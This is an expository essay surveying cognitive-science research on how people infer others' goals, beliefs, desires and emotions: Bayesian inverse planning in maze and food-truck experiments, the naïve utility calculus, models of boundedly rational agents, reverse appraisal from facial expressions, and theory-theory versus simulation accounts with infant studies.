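The researchers tried three versions of inverse planning, which differed only in the goals an alien could have. They also tried a heuristic based only on the circle's latest step. The table gives the correlation of each with participants' average ratings, tested on data it was not fitted to.

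| Version | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stops on the way to a final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic did almost as well as the best version of inverse planning, because most of the paths were easy to interpret and the latest step was usually enough to infer the goal. Their predictions differed when the circle had gone round the wall despite the gap and its latest steps fitted both A and B. Participants then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them about equal. The heuristic did far worse in the third experiment, where observers had to use one journey to predict another.

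Even someone using the heuristic assumes that the alien is roughly rational. The researchers built the heuristic as a special case of the version with changing goals, in which the alien may pick a new goal after every step. The person using it still looks for a goal that would make the latest step sensible. Its success in the first experiment is therefore evidence that people could often infer goals without remembering the path, but it doesn't show whether they could do so without assuming that the alien has a purpose.

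The third experiment also showed how people avoid inferring too many goals. An observer could explain any path by supposing that the alien wanted to visit every square along it. Bayesian inference penalises this explanation because a long list of intermediate goals has a low prior probability. Participants inferred an intermediate stop when the detour was large, and became more confident when the alien made the same detour from different starting points. Observers cannot use simplicity to choose between a planner and its negative, but they can use it to choose between goals once they have fixed the planner.

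No single version matched participants' ratings best in all three experiments. Participants seemed to expect changing goals in the first two and intermediate stops in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people also infer the kind of goal from the behaviour. For each experiment, they calculated how well each version explained all the paths, and the version that explained them best also best matched participants' ratings. This supports their suggestion, but they made it after seeing the results. The best value of β also varied, from 0.5 in the second experiment to 5 in the third, although many nearby values did almost as well. The experiments therefore support the general form of the inference more than they support any particular prior or level of noise.

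They also don't show how people arrive at their assumption of rationality. Observers might apply a theory of how agents behave, or use their own planning ability to simulate what they would do in the alien's place. The researchers point out that both fit their model.

### A lunch truck that is not there

The aliens could see the whole maze, so their beliefs always matched the facts. To study beliefs, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes visit his campus, which has two parking spots. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he goes back to the Korean truck.

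Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had thought the Mexican truck would probably be in the far spot, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. A rule such as "people want what they walk towards" could not produce this answer, because he walked towards the Lebanese truck and ended at the Korean one.

The model explains the answer by adding sight and changing beliefs to the formula. For a single action, it is

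P(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

where S is the situation, P inside the brackets is what the student sees, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after he sees it, D is his desires and A is his action. From right to left, the terms after the equation's ∝ sign are the prior, what he can see from where he stands, how he revises his beliefs, and how he acts on them. Each of the last three assumes that he is approximately rational or that his eyes work. When he rounds the corner, he learns that the far spot holds the Lebanese truck. Turning back then makes sense only if he likes Korean food better than Lebanese, and the long walk makes sense only if he hoped for something better than either.

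In the first experiment, 16 participants rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 scenes. The researchers compared their model with two reduced versions. One assumed that he always knew where the trucks were, and the other assumed that walking took him no effort. They also tested a third model that predicted the ratings directly from cues such as movement towards a truck, without representing mental states. Its weights were fitted to participants' answers.

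In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online inferred the locations of three carts from how a man searched for them. They knew that he liked the Afghan cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian, and that either of the first two might be closed. In one scene, he can see the north spot from the start, but he goes to look at the west spot and then returns north without checking the east. He would not have settled for the north cart if he still hoped to find the Afghan one. Participants concluded that he had found the Afghan cart closed in the west, that the Burmese cart was in the north, and that the Colombian cart had to be in the east, which matched the model's inference.

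| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| He always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

If the model assumes that walking takes no effort, it can barely predict observers' judgements about the student's beliefs. The student might then wander round the building for no particular reason, so his detour no longer indicates what he expected to find there. Observers seem to infer beliefs, desires and effort together.

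The movement cues match the full model on beliefs. Baker and colleagues reply that the cues' predictions fall mostly into two clusters and miss the gradations in people's answers. This is a fair reply, but it also shows that a high correlation is a coarse measure of agreement. The cues do clearly worse on desires. They also required new weights for each experiment, 10 for the first and 48 for the second, whereas the full model used the same principles in both. A person who relied on learned cues would need a separate set for every kind of situation.

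The high correlation for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment tested the model's account of desires on closer to seven cases than 73. The 73 scenes belong to only seven basic types, such as going straight to the near truck or looking behind the building and coming back, and people's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenes had almost no correlation with the desire ratings (0.07) and a modest correlation with the belief ratings (0.28).

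The model also requires a great deal of calculation. For the carts, it had to compute a plan for every initial belief the searcher might have in each of 24 possible worlds, which come from six ways to place three carts and four combinations of open and closed. Ten carts in ten spots, nine of which might be closed, would give about 1.9 billion worlds. Planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, and the observer has to repeat it for every hypothesis about someone else.

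Baker and colleagues answer the objection that brains are too slow for the model by saying that it describes which conclusions people reach and makes no claim about the steps they take to reach them. People might estimate desires while holding beliefs fixed, then revise the beliefs to fit those desires, and continue to alternate. They might also make many routine inferences by fast pattern recognition. However, this answer makes the model harder to distinguish from heuristics. Someone who used good enough shortcuts would reach the same conclusions in most cases, and experiments could tell the difference only where the shortcuts fail, as the latest-step heuristic did when people had to predict a new journey.

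### What effort reveals

The student's detour indicated a strong desire because it took effort. The central proposal of *The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) is that, from a young age, people assume others choose goals and actions to get the largest reward relative to the cost, which includes effort. The utility of an action is U = R − C, where R is the reward of the outcome and C is the cost of getting there.

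In the café example, the effort a woman makes helps an observer judge how strong her desire is. Suppose the observer knows that she prefers the far café, but not by how much. It is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5 to her, and the near one is worth 1. If both cafés were equally close and she chose the one she prefers, the probability that her preference is strong would rise only from 0.5 to 0.57, because she would probably make that choice with either preference. If reaching it took extra effort equal to 3 on the same scale, the probability would rise to 0.86, because she would seldom walk that far with the weak preference.

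The theory extends this reasoning to character. People judge someone who refuses to give up a minute for a friend differently from someone who refuses to give up a month. According to the theory, this is because the refusals imply different things about how much each person values the friend. According to Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, people use the same calculation to judge who is competent, who deserves praise or blame, and who is friendly or hostile.

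An early test, *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions*, asked people to judge the costs and rewards for agents moving through complicated scenes. Its model matched their judgements better than one that inferred only the agent's goal. In 2020, Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum published a more complete formal version, *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding*. It separates desires, goals and intentions so it can handle scenes with several objects and several episodes of action. For example, someone may want five things in a shop, decide to fetch two, and then choose which to pick up first.

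People differ in how unpleasant they find the same action, however, and a single choice reveals only how that unpleasantness compares with the reward. A man who climbs a hill to a restaurant may love the food or may simply like climbing. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time* (Zhang, Wu and Jokinen, 2024) gives the example of Janice, who takes tea when the coffee is on a high shelf. She may prefer tea, or she may not want to climb a ladder. The next day she uses a stool to get the tea, while the coffee is higher still. This is slightly stronger evidence that she prefers tea, but she may still be afraid of heights. On the third day both jars are within easy reach and she takes the coffee, so the observer concludes that she preferred coffee all along and was avoiding the climb.

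The experiment replaced Janice with a robot that could recharge at a red or a blue station. Ten people recruited online watched eight robots make five journeys each, and after every journey they rated which station that robot preferred. The model's estimate after each journey became its prior for the next. In one series, the robot went to the red station when that station was closer, and only the last journey revealed that it preferred blue. Participants then changed their minds, and the model's estimates changed too. Overall, the model accounted for the average ratings fairly well (R² = 0.78) without being fitted to participants' answers, although its estimates were more cautious than theirs.

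This is a small study, and its instructions gave participants much of the inference it was testing. Participants were told that each robot had a hidden preference and wanted to save energy, so they did not have to work out that it was weighing a reward against the energy needed to get it. The maze experiments similarly told participants that the circles were intelligent and had goals. In ordinary life, people also have to decide whether a movement has a purpose.

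The maze, truck and robot experiments all compared a model with the average of many people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues justify their small sample by the close agreement between participants. When people agree less, the average can mislead. If half the observers are certain that the robot prefers red and the other half are certain that it prefers blue, the average probability for each colour is one half. A model that assigns equal probability to both colours would fit that average perfectly, although no observer thinks they are equally likely.

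A match with people's ratings also doesn't show that the ratings are true. The circles in the maze were drawings with no desires, so the experiments could measure only whether a formula reproduces people's conclusions.

### When plans go wrong

Noisy rationality allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Suppose a woman eats cake every night, and an observer considers two possibilities: fruit is worth 1 to her and cake −1, or the reverse. If β = 1, each supper of cake multiplies the odds that she prefers cake by e², about 7.4. After a week, those odds have grown by a factor of about 1.2 million, and the observer would practically rule out weakness of will. People who know her might still consider it a possible explanation years later. Their model of how she plans must therefore allow for more kinds of failure than the single number β can represent.

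The food-truck experiment could not settle how people interpret failures of this kind, because the researchers analysed only 73 of their 78 scenes and left out the five that were inconsistent with a rational student.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) infers someone's goal by modelling them as a planner who searches only a limited distance ahead, acts on the partial plan they have found, and then plans again. For example, someone who wants a blue gem in a maze of locked doors might use her only key on the nearest door and then discover that she needed it for another one. An observer who expects perfect planning would conclude that she wanted something else, because a perfect planner who wanted the gem would have saved the key. An observer who expects her to look only a few steps ahead can recognise that she wanted the gem and failed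 to get it.

Assuming that people don't plan everything in advance changes how confident an observer is about a person's goal, and it means she has to infer both the goal and a plan that the person may never complete. It also reduces calculation for both of them, because the observer doesn't have to plan everything in advance either. She keeps several guesses about the person's goal and current plan, extends them as she sees new actions, and drops those that fit badly. In the researchers' tests, this method inferred goals more accurately than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, including on paths where the agent failed or had to turn back.

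Alanqary and colleagues compared such models with human judgement in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021). Their model allowed for three sources of error: a person might confuse her goal with a similar one, plan badly because she did not think far enough ahead, or do something she did not intend. Participants inferred goals in a puzzle with gems behind locked doors and in a block-stacking task. The model explained their inferences better than the alternatives did.

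Each kind of mistake added to a planner gives the observer another way to explain an action without changing her mind about what the person wants. If she allows enough kinds, she can attribute almost any goal to anyone, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes. The models avoid this by making mistakes less probable than competent action and by allowing only three kinds. None of these is weakness of will, so explaining the cake-eater would still require a separate assumption.

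In their food truck study, Baker and colleagues also suggest that people may expect too much rationality of each other. Moving through space to get food is an ancient problem that people may solve nearly optimally, so observers who assume good planning there will usually be right. But they may make the same assumption about gambles or savings, where people plan much less well. The researchers suggest that this may explain why experiments in which people violate the rules of rational choice are so striking, since the violations are surprising only to someone who expects rationality. They did not test this idea. If it is correct, observers will sometimes treat a person's mistake as evidence of what that person wanted.

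## How people infer emotions, and desires from emotions

The audience that watched the speaker freeze concluded that she was afraid, and fear is neither a belief nor a desire. Inverse planning does not model feelings, but people reason about them in two directions. They use what someone wanted and expected to predict how an event will make her feel, and they use her reaction to infer the desires and expectations that would explain it.

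The forward direction resembles appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories in which emotions arise from how people evaluate events against their desires and beliefs. These evaluations, called appraisals, include whether the event gave the person what they wanted, how likely it had seemed, and who caused it. Cognitive scientists have asked whether ordinary people hold a similar theory about each other. They might do so even if appraisal theory were wrong about how emotions arise.

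The backward direction is called reverse appraisal. A man opens a letter and his face falls. If this is disappointment, he had hoped for something and the letter does not contain it, so one look reveals both a hope and its failure. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2019), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, write the inference as P(b, d | e, o), the probability of a belief b and a desire d given an emotion e and an outcome o. If the outcome did not depend on what he believed or wanted, Bayes' rule gives

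P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

The first factor on the right is the forward prediction, so people can reason backward from a feeling to its cause only if they already have a view about which events cause which feelings.

### A wheel with three prizes

To study how people infer emotions, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, recruited 100 people online and showed them a stick figure spinning a wheel with three cash prizes, such as $25, $60 and $100. When the wheel stopped, they rated how strongly the figure felt each of eight emotions, on scales from 1 to 9. A gamble suits this purpose because the player's goal is obvious and his expected winnings are easy to calculate, as the average of the prizes weighted by each one's share of the wheel.

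The researchers tried seven features of the result as predictors. In the first experiment, three were enough for most of the emotions: the amount won, the gap between that amount and the expected one, and the size of the gap regardless of its sign. For happiness, the model is

happiness = c₀ + c₁ × won + c₂ × gap + c₃ × |gap|

With data pooled from three experiments, c₁ was about 0.041, c₂ 0.036 and c₃ −0.015. For a given prize, each dollar above expectation therefore adds 0.021 points to the happiness that observers attribute to the player, while each dollar below it subtracts 0.051. Economists have long found this asymmetry, called loss aversion, in people's own choices, and observers seem to expect it in others. The pooled data also showed a small effect of near misses. When the pointer stopped just short of the $100 sector, observers lowered their rating of the player's happiness by about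 as much as if he had lost $2.

In a second experiment, a grey square hid the place where the wheel had stopped. Another 122 people saw only the player's emotions, shown on eight labelled sliders, and judged how likely he was to have won each prize. Ong and colleagues predicted these judgements by applying Bayes' rule to the forward model, with the size of each sector as the prior and one adjustable parameter for noise. The predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.81. The judgements of one half of the participants correlated with those of the other half at 0.90, so the model left little consistent variation unexplained. People's forward and backward inferences are evidently consistent with each other. But participants read the player's emotions directly from the sliders, which people can't do outside a laboratory.

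### What a game-show contestant will feel

The player at the wheel makes no choices, so observers have nothing to infer his character from. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) used a British game show in which two contestants secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they talk in front of the audience and usually promise to split.

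The model of the observer has three stages. It first uses inverse planning to infer from a contestant's choice what he cares about and what he expected his opponent to do. In simplified form, his utility is

U = w₁ × money − w₂ × lead − w₃ × deficit

where "lead" is how much more he gets than his opponent, "deficit" is how much less, and the weights measure how much he cares about each. Further terms represent his concern for what the audience will conclude about those weights.

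Once the opponent's choice is known, the model calculates appraisals, which compare what the contestant got with what he expected, with what he would have got by choosing differently, and with what he would have got if his opponent had chosen differently. The last stage translates the appraisals into 20 emotion words, using weights fitted to the predictions of 554 observers. Gratitude, for instance, increases when the opponent could have left him with nothing but didn't.

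Houlihan and colleagues then tested the model against 1,512 other observers, who predicted the emotions of 20 contestants, each described by a photograph and a line such as "Software engineer at Google". They compared the model with a version that ignored what a contestant's choice revealed about him, and with one in which contestants cared only about money. The table shows how closely each model's predictions agreed with the observers', where 1 is perfect agreement.

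| Model | All predictions | Differences between a particular contestant and contestants in general |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| No inference from the choice | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Money only | 0.66 | 0.12 |

The money-only version does not capture how much observers' predictions of emotions depend on how contestants won the money. A contestant whose opponent steals goes home with nothing whether he splits or steals, but observers predicted more envy if he had split and more guilt if he had stolen. For a given pot, they expected someone who shared it to feel about as much joy as someone who took all of it.

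The money-only version also uses far fewer appraisals, which may partly explain why it does worse. The comparison with the second version is cleaner, because that version has the same appraisals as the full model and lacks only the inference from the contestant's choice. It predicts emotions nearly as well on average, but almost completely fails to tailor its predictions to individual contestants. Observers thought the software engineer cared more than a city councilman about not coming off worse, even when both had split, and so predicted that he would feel more envy when his opponent stole. The full model reproduced this difference, helped by starting assumptions about each contestant that came from other observers' ratings of what he valued.

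Houlihan and colleagues aimed to describe the theory that observers use, and did not check what the contestants felt. Their model also doesn't explain how people learn what envy is, because it learned the meaning of each emotion word from observers who already knew it.

### One application, two desires

Suppose a woman applies for a job in another city. She may want to move, or she may prefer to stay and have applied only because her mother urged her to. An observer considers these explanations equally likely, and under either one she would apply with probability 0.9. He therefore learns nothing about which is true from seeing her apply, even if she goes on to apply for ten more such jobs.

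Then a letter arrives with an offer or a rejection, and her reaction gives evidence about which of the two desires she has, which her choice could not. Suppose she looks disappointed with probability 0.8 if the letter goes against what she wants and 0.2 if it doesn't, and looks pleased otherwise. If she looks disappointed at a rejection, the probability that she wanted to move rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If she looks disappointed at an offer, it falls to 0.2.

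The observer has to know what the letter contained to infer what she wanted from her expression. If offers and rejections are equally likely and he sees only her face, she is as likely to look disappointed if she wanted an offer as if she wanted a rejection, so the probability he assigns to each desire stays at 0.5.

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested a harder case in which the observer knows neither the belief nor the desire. Grace hears a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She may want him to live or to die, and she may believe he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned what had happened to John, saw a photograph of Grace's face as she found out, and rated the four combinations of belief and desire.

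From this single reaction, 52 participants could tell what Grace wanted but mostly couldn't tell what she had believed. They rated the right combination of belief and desire above the other three in only two of eight conditions. Another 57 people also saw her face beforehand, as she anticipated John's fate, and they rated the right combination highest in all eight. For example, if John has died and Grace looks pleased, she wanted him dead. If she had looked unhappy a moment earlier, she must have expected him to be alive.

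The researchers also made Grace look surprised whenever her belief turned out to be false, which should have revealed that belief in the first experiment. Participants made little use of her surprise, and separate raters hardly distinguished the situations in which she should look surprised from those in which she should not. This is odd, because even babies seem to use surprise. Infants of 12 to 18 months normally look longer at an improbable event than a probable one, but *Expecting the Unexpected* found that this difference shrank or reversed when another person had looked surprised, as if the infants had revised their expectations.

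In two further experiments, Grace caused the outcome herself, in a chemical factory where she might believe a substance to be sugar or poison. Observers then had her action to interpret as well, and the full formula is

P(B, D | A, O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, A, O) × P(R₀ | B, D, A) × P(A | B, D) × P(B, D)

where B is her belief, D her desire, A her action, O the outcome, and R₀ and R₁ her reactions before and after she learns it. The third factor on the right is the assumption of rational action. When Grace's action made little sense given her mental state, as when she wanted John to live but thought the substance was poison, participants failed to recover her belief even after seeing both reactions. They apparently trusted her rationality more than her face.

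The model's predictions correlated with people's inferences at 0.95 or above in every experiment. Its inputs were other participants' judgements of how plausible each belief, action and expression was, so the result shows that people reason consistently from their assumptions about faces, but not that those assumptions are right. Wu and colleagues made Grace's faces themselves, assuming that people look happy when they get what they want.

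### How much a face reveals

That premise is in dispute. On an old view, which Ong and colleagues trace to Charles Darwin and the psychologist Paul Ekman, facial expressions show emotions in a way that people everywhere can read. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for the common assumption that people can readily infer emotions from facial movements. They point out that this assumption influences legal judgments, policy decisions and national security protocols. They concluded that facial movements are unreliable signals of emotion, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019). Some companies were then trying out software that tracks job applicants' faces during interviews. If Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues are right, such software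 may detect a scowl without detecting what it means.

A later study examined professional actors, who try to make emotions recognisable. Barrett argued that if scowls had evolved to communicate anger, famous actors should scowl when, and only when, they portray anger. According to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, the actors used a variety of facial expressions for the same emotion, and similar expressions did not reliably go with the same emotion. This is evidence against a fixed match between expressions and emotions, but it is weaker evidence about felt emotion, because an actor playing an angry man may not be angry.

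Researchers who model these inferences can accept much of this criticism. Wu and colleagues assume only that, in a well-specified context and a shared culture, people can infer some emotional content from a face, with some probability. They leave aside whether expressions are universal. An unreliable sign can still change the probability that someone feels an emotion, but the size of the change depends heavily on the situation. For example, a red face and shouting are stronger evidence of anger in some situations than in others.

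Suppose that angry people go red and shout 30% of the time. Someone has just driven into a man's parked car, which would make most people angry, so the probability that he is angry is 0.6 before anyone looks at him. People who are not angry rarely go red and shout in a car park, say 2% of the time, so if he does, the probability that he is angry rises to 0.96. If he is instead in a football crowd whose team has just scored, the prior probability of anger is perhaps 0.01, and half of the people who are not angry are red and shouting. The probability that he is angry, given that he is red and shouting, is then 0.006. Context affects both how likely anger was beforehand and what else could produce the same behaviour.

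Ong and colleagues measured how people combine the two kinds of evidence. In their third experiment, 465 participants saw the player's prize, his computer-generated face, or both, paired at random. The model for both together was

P(e | o, f) ∝ P(e | o) × P(e | f) / P(e)

where f is the face. The more precisely a cue indicates an emotion, the more it influences the answer. The table gives each model's correlation with people's ratings.

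| Trials | Face only | Prize only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairings | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Unhappy face, largest prize | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Happy face, smallest prize | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

When faces and prizes conflicted, people gave more weight to whichever was positive. The model did too, because participants had agreed more closely about what happy faces and large prizes meant on their own. The researchers warn against treating this preference for positive cues as a general law.

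The formula assumes that the face and the prize are independent once the emotion is fixed, and a fourth experiment, which used words instead of faces, exposed a weakness in this assumption. Participants rated the player's happiness at 2.66 out of 9 when they knew only that he had said "dang", 8.18 when they knew only that he had won a particular large prize, and 8.75 when they knew both, so adding a discouraging word made him seem happier. Ong and colleagues suggest that people heard "dang" as sarcasm or exaggeration. If so, the prize changed what the word meant, which the formula can't represent because it multiplies two separate probabilities. A later test of the same formula, *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, found that how much people combine faces and context differs between emotions and between people.

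Someone could try to replace the rule about red faces with a better one by collecting statistics, but the new rule would still depend on an assumption about people that didn't come from the faces alone. To find out how often angry people go red, a researcher first has to know who is angry. She can ask people, provoke them, or hire actors, but she then has to assume that they report their feelings correctly, that the provocation worked, or that acted anger resembles real anger. Asking is less reliable than it seems. Ong and colleagues cite evidence that people identify their own emotions partly by applying the same kind of intuitive theory to their situation and bodily sensations.

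### What reactions add to choices

People's choices are evidence of what they want only when they have a choice to make. Wu and colleagues mention the 715 million people who watched Germany beat Argentina in the 2014 World Cup final. None of them could affect the result, but an observer could have told which team most of them supported from their faces when the winning goal went in.

Reactions can also help distinguish a preference from a mistake. If the woman who eats cake every night looks dismayed each time she finishes, an observer has reason to doubt that she prefers it. Ong and colleagues argue that existing models have to explain every action as either purposeful or random, and that emotions would provide another kind of cause. Fear explains why the speaker stands still without implying that she wants to.

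Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when the observer can see emotional expressions. A person's expressions are part of her policy, so an observer who reverses her desires, her planning and the link between satisfaction and smiling will predict exactly the same choices and expressions. But if he assumes that people generally look pleased when they get what they want, he can rule out the account in which the woman is a perverse anti-optimiser, because she would then look miserable after every meal, which she presumably doesn't. He can do this without assuming that she chooses well, and can then use her reactions to judge how well she does choose. This replaces an assumption about planning with one about feeling. If he is willing to make both, each provides some check on the other.

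However, reactions are a poor measure of how much someone wants something, because they depend on what the person expected. By the happiness formula for the wheel, observers would rate a player who wins $50 after expecting $30 about one point happier than a player who wins $60 after expecting $80, though both would rather have $60. A helper that judged outcomes by how pleased people looked would wrongly rank the $50 win higher. It could also make people look more pleased just by lowering their expectations.

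People's reports of their own happiness raise a similar difficulty. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had people learn by trial and error which option paid off, and varied reward size independently of reward probability. Momentary happiness depended on how unexpected a success or failure was, not on the size of the reward, although reward size did affect people's choices. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, by contrast, happiness during lotteries increased with guaranteed rewards as well as with better-than-expected results, and the best-fitting model also included whether the participant was responsible for the outcome. *Time matters* compared how well current and expected feelings predicted choices, and found that their predictive value varied with the task and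 differed considerably between participants. An observer therefore cannot assume that a given level of happiness always indicates the same strength of preference.

A reaction can also mislead an observer about which outcome a person wants. Many societies have display rules, conventions about which feelings one should show and to whom. Suppose the job applicant opens her letter in front of her mother. Because she knows what her mother hopes to see, she now looks disappointed at a rejection with probability 0.8 if she wanted to move and 0.7 if she would rather stay. An observer who knows this should put the probability that she wanted to move at only 0.53 after seeing her disappointed look, but one who doesn't realise that she is performing for her mother will still put it at 0.8. If she acts well enough, she could leave the observer at 0.5 or persuade him of the opposite of what she wants.

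She may also be both hurt that the firm turned her down and relieved that she can stay. *Naïve Theories of Emotions* reports that people attribute conflict or uncertainty to others more readily when an experience is unpleasant, when feelings are ambivalent, and when an emotion does not fit the norm for the event. Ong and colleagues give the example of an Olympic athlete who cries after winning gold. Observers can recognise that the athlete's feelings are mixed but cannot tell from the tears how much each one counts. Similarly, if the applicant's hurt shows more than her relief, her face will suggest that she wanted to go.

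## Where the shared assumptions about minds come from

An observer who infers what people want from where they walk or from their facial expressions already assumes that people mostly pursue what they want and look pleased when they get it. She could not have learned this from behaviour alone, because the opposite assumptions fit behaviour equally well. She must have been born with these assumptions, noticed that they were true of herself, or learned them from other people. Psychologists and philosophers have defended each of these answers, although most were asking how children come to understand people at all, not what could justify the labels.

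### A theory, learned or built in

Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children understand people using something like a scientific theory, a view known as theory-theory. Like atoms in chemistry, beliefs and desires are unseen but explain what happens. When the theory leads to a wrong prediction, the child revises it.

The best argument for this view is that children's mistakes change with age in an orderly way. In a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, children hear about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in one cupboard. His mother moves it to another while he is away, and the children have to say where Maxi will look. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports that none of the three-year-olds passed, and that children began to succeed between the ages of four and six. When Wellman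 and colleagues pooled many such tests in 2001, fewer than 20% of children aged two and a half answered correctly, compared with about half of those a year older. The youngest children were not guessing, because guessing between two cupboards would have made about half of their answers correct. They seem to have expected Maxi to go where the chocolate really was, as if people acted on the facts rather than on their beliefs.

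Theory-theory does not by itself explain where the most basic assumptions come from. Suppose a child thought that people want what they actually don't want, and vice versa, and also thought that people avoid what they want. Her predictions would all be correct, so she would have no reason to revise her theory. Gopnik accepts that infants begin with some innate theory. Children could then add details to it, such as the idea that beliefs can be false, while keeping the original assumption that people pursue what they want.

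Alan Leslie proposed that an innate mechanism matures early and gives children the concepts of pretending, believing and wanting. His main argument comes from pretend play, which *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) dates to between 18 and 24 months. A toddler who watches her mother talk into a banana has to distinguish what is true of the banana from what her mother is pretending about it. The Maxi test similarly requires children to distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is. On Leslie's view, three-year-olds have the concept of belief but fail the test for another reason, such as difficulty ignoring what they themselves know.

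Nativists have also appealed to autism, because early studies found that autistic children had particular trouble with such tests. This argument is weaker than it once looked. Zimmer describes the later findings as inconsistent, and large brain-imaging studies have found similar activity in autistic and non-autistic people during these tasks.

### One's own mind as the model

Robert Gordon, Alvin Goldman and Jane Heal doubted that people need a theory for most of this work. On their view, called simulation theory, an observer uses her own mind as a model of someone else's. For example, a woman in the audience imagines standing on the stage, wanting the talk to go well and looking out at three hundred faces. She finds that she would be frightened and attributes fear to the speaker, without needing to know any general truth about crowds and fear.

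This account is attractive because it is simple. Someone who wants to predict a friend's answer to 17 times 6 can multiply the numbers herself, without consulting a theory of the friend's arithmetic. Heal used this kind of case to argue that people predict each other's conclusions by thinking about the same subject, since a theory that covered everything a person might think about would be impossibly large.

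Simulation also answers Armstrong and Mindermann's point that a reasonable description of human planning has to include a lot of detail about human error. An observer who simulates doesn't need that description, because her own planner makes the same sort of mistakes and she can run it without knowing how it works. She gives it desires and beliefs, sees what it would do, and tries other desires until the result matches what the other person did.

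She also gets the labels from her own case. She can't inspect her planner, but she knows which of its inputs she calls desires. If the other person's mind works like hers, the same labels apply to him, and she has something close to structured white-box access to him without seeing inside his head.

How well this works depends on how similar the two people are. In the example of the two cafés, an observer who would find the longer walk a burden of 3 points assigns a probability of 0.86 to the woman strongly preferring the far café. If the woman enjoys walking and doesn't find the distance a burden, the correct probability is 0.57. The observer has then used the wrong planner, and can't detect the error from the walk alone.

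The account also assumes that the observer has identified her own mental states correctly. Goldman thought that people identify their own mental states by introspection and then attribute them to others. Gordon denied that introspection was needed. He pointed out that I find out whether I believe it is raining by looking at the weather rather than examining my mind. This is plausible for beliefs but harder to extend to desires, particularly conflicting ones. The weak-willed cake-eater can imagine the cake vividly and still not know whether she wants to be a person who eats it. If she has to infer her own desires partly from her behaviour, she faces a version of the problem that simulation was supposed to solve.

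Most researchers now accept some mixture of theory and simulation, as Goldman later did. To simulate a stranger, a person has to decide which of her own tastes and beliefs to set aside, which requires some knowledge of how people differ. Langley and colleagues suggest that context partly determines which strategy succeeds. The inverse-planning experiments with adults fit both accounts. Infants are more informative about where the assumptions begin, because nobody has yet explained to them how minds work.

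### What infants expect of agents

In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the infants had grown used to it, the researchers removed the barrier. The small circle then either made the same jump or went straight to the larger circle, a path the infants had not seen it take before. Infants usually look longer at what surprises them, and these infants looked longer at the familiar jump. Infants who had first seen the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way showed no such difference. This suggests that the first group expected the circle to reach its goal by the most efficient route.

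Liu and colleagues extended this work in 2017 with ten-month-olds. The infants watched an animated character approach two others. The character would jump a low barrier to reach either of them, but a higher one only for the first. When the barriers were gone and the character could choose freely, infants looked longer if it went to the second. They seem to have inferred which goal it valued more from the effort it was willing to make for each, much as adults do with the longer walk to the café. The result held when the researchers replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different width, so the infants were probably responding to effort in general and not to the height of a jump.

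Infants may also assume that one mind does not work against itself. A research summary by Central European University in Vienna describes a 2026 study by Olivier Mascaro and Ágnes Kovács in which infants saw one hand reach for an item and a second hand block it. The infants then saw whether the hands belonged to one person or two, and were surprised when it was one. The researchers concluded that children do not learn this expectation gradually, and that it may be a core part of how humans understand each other.

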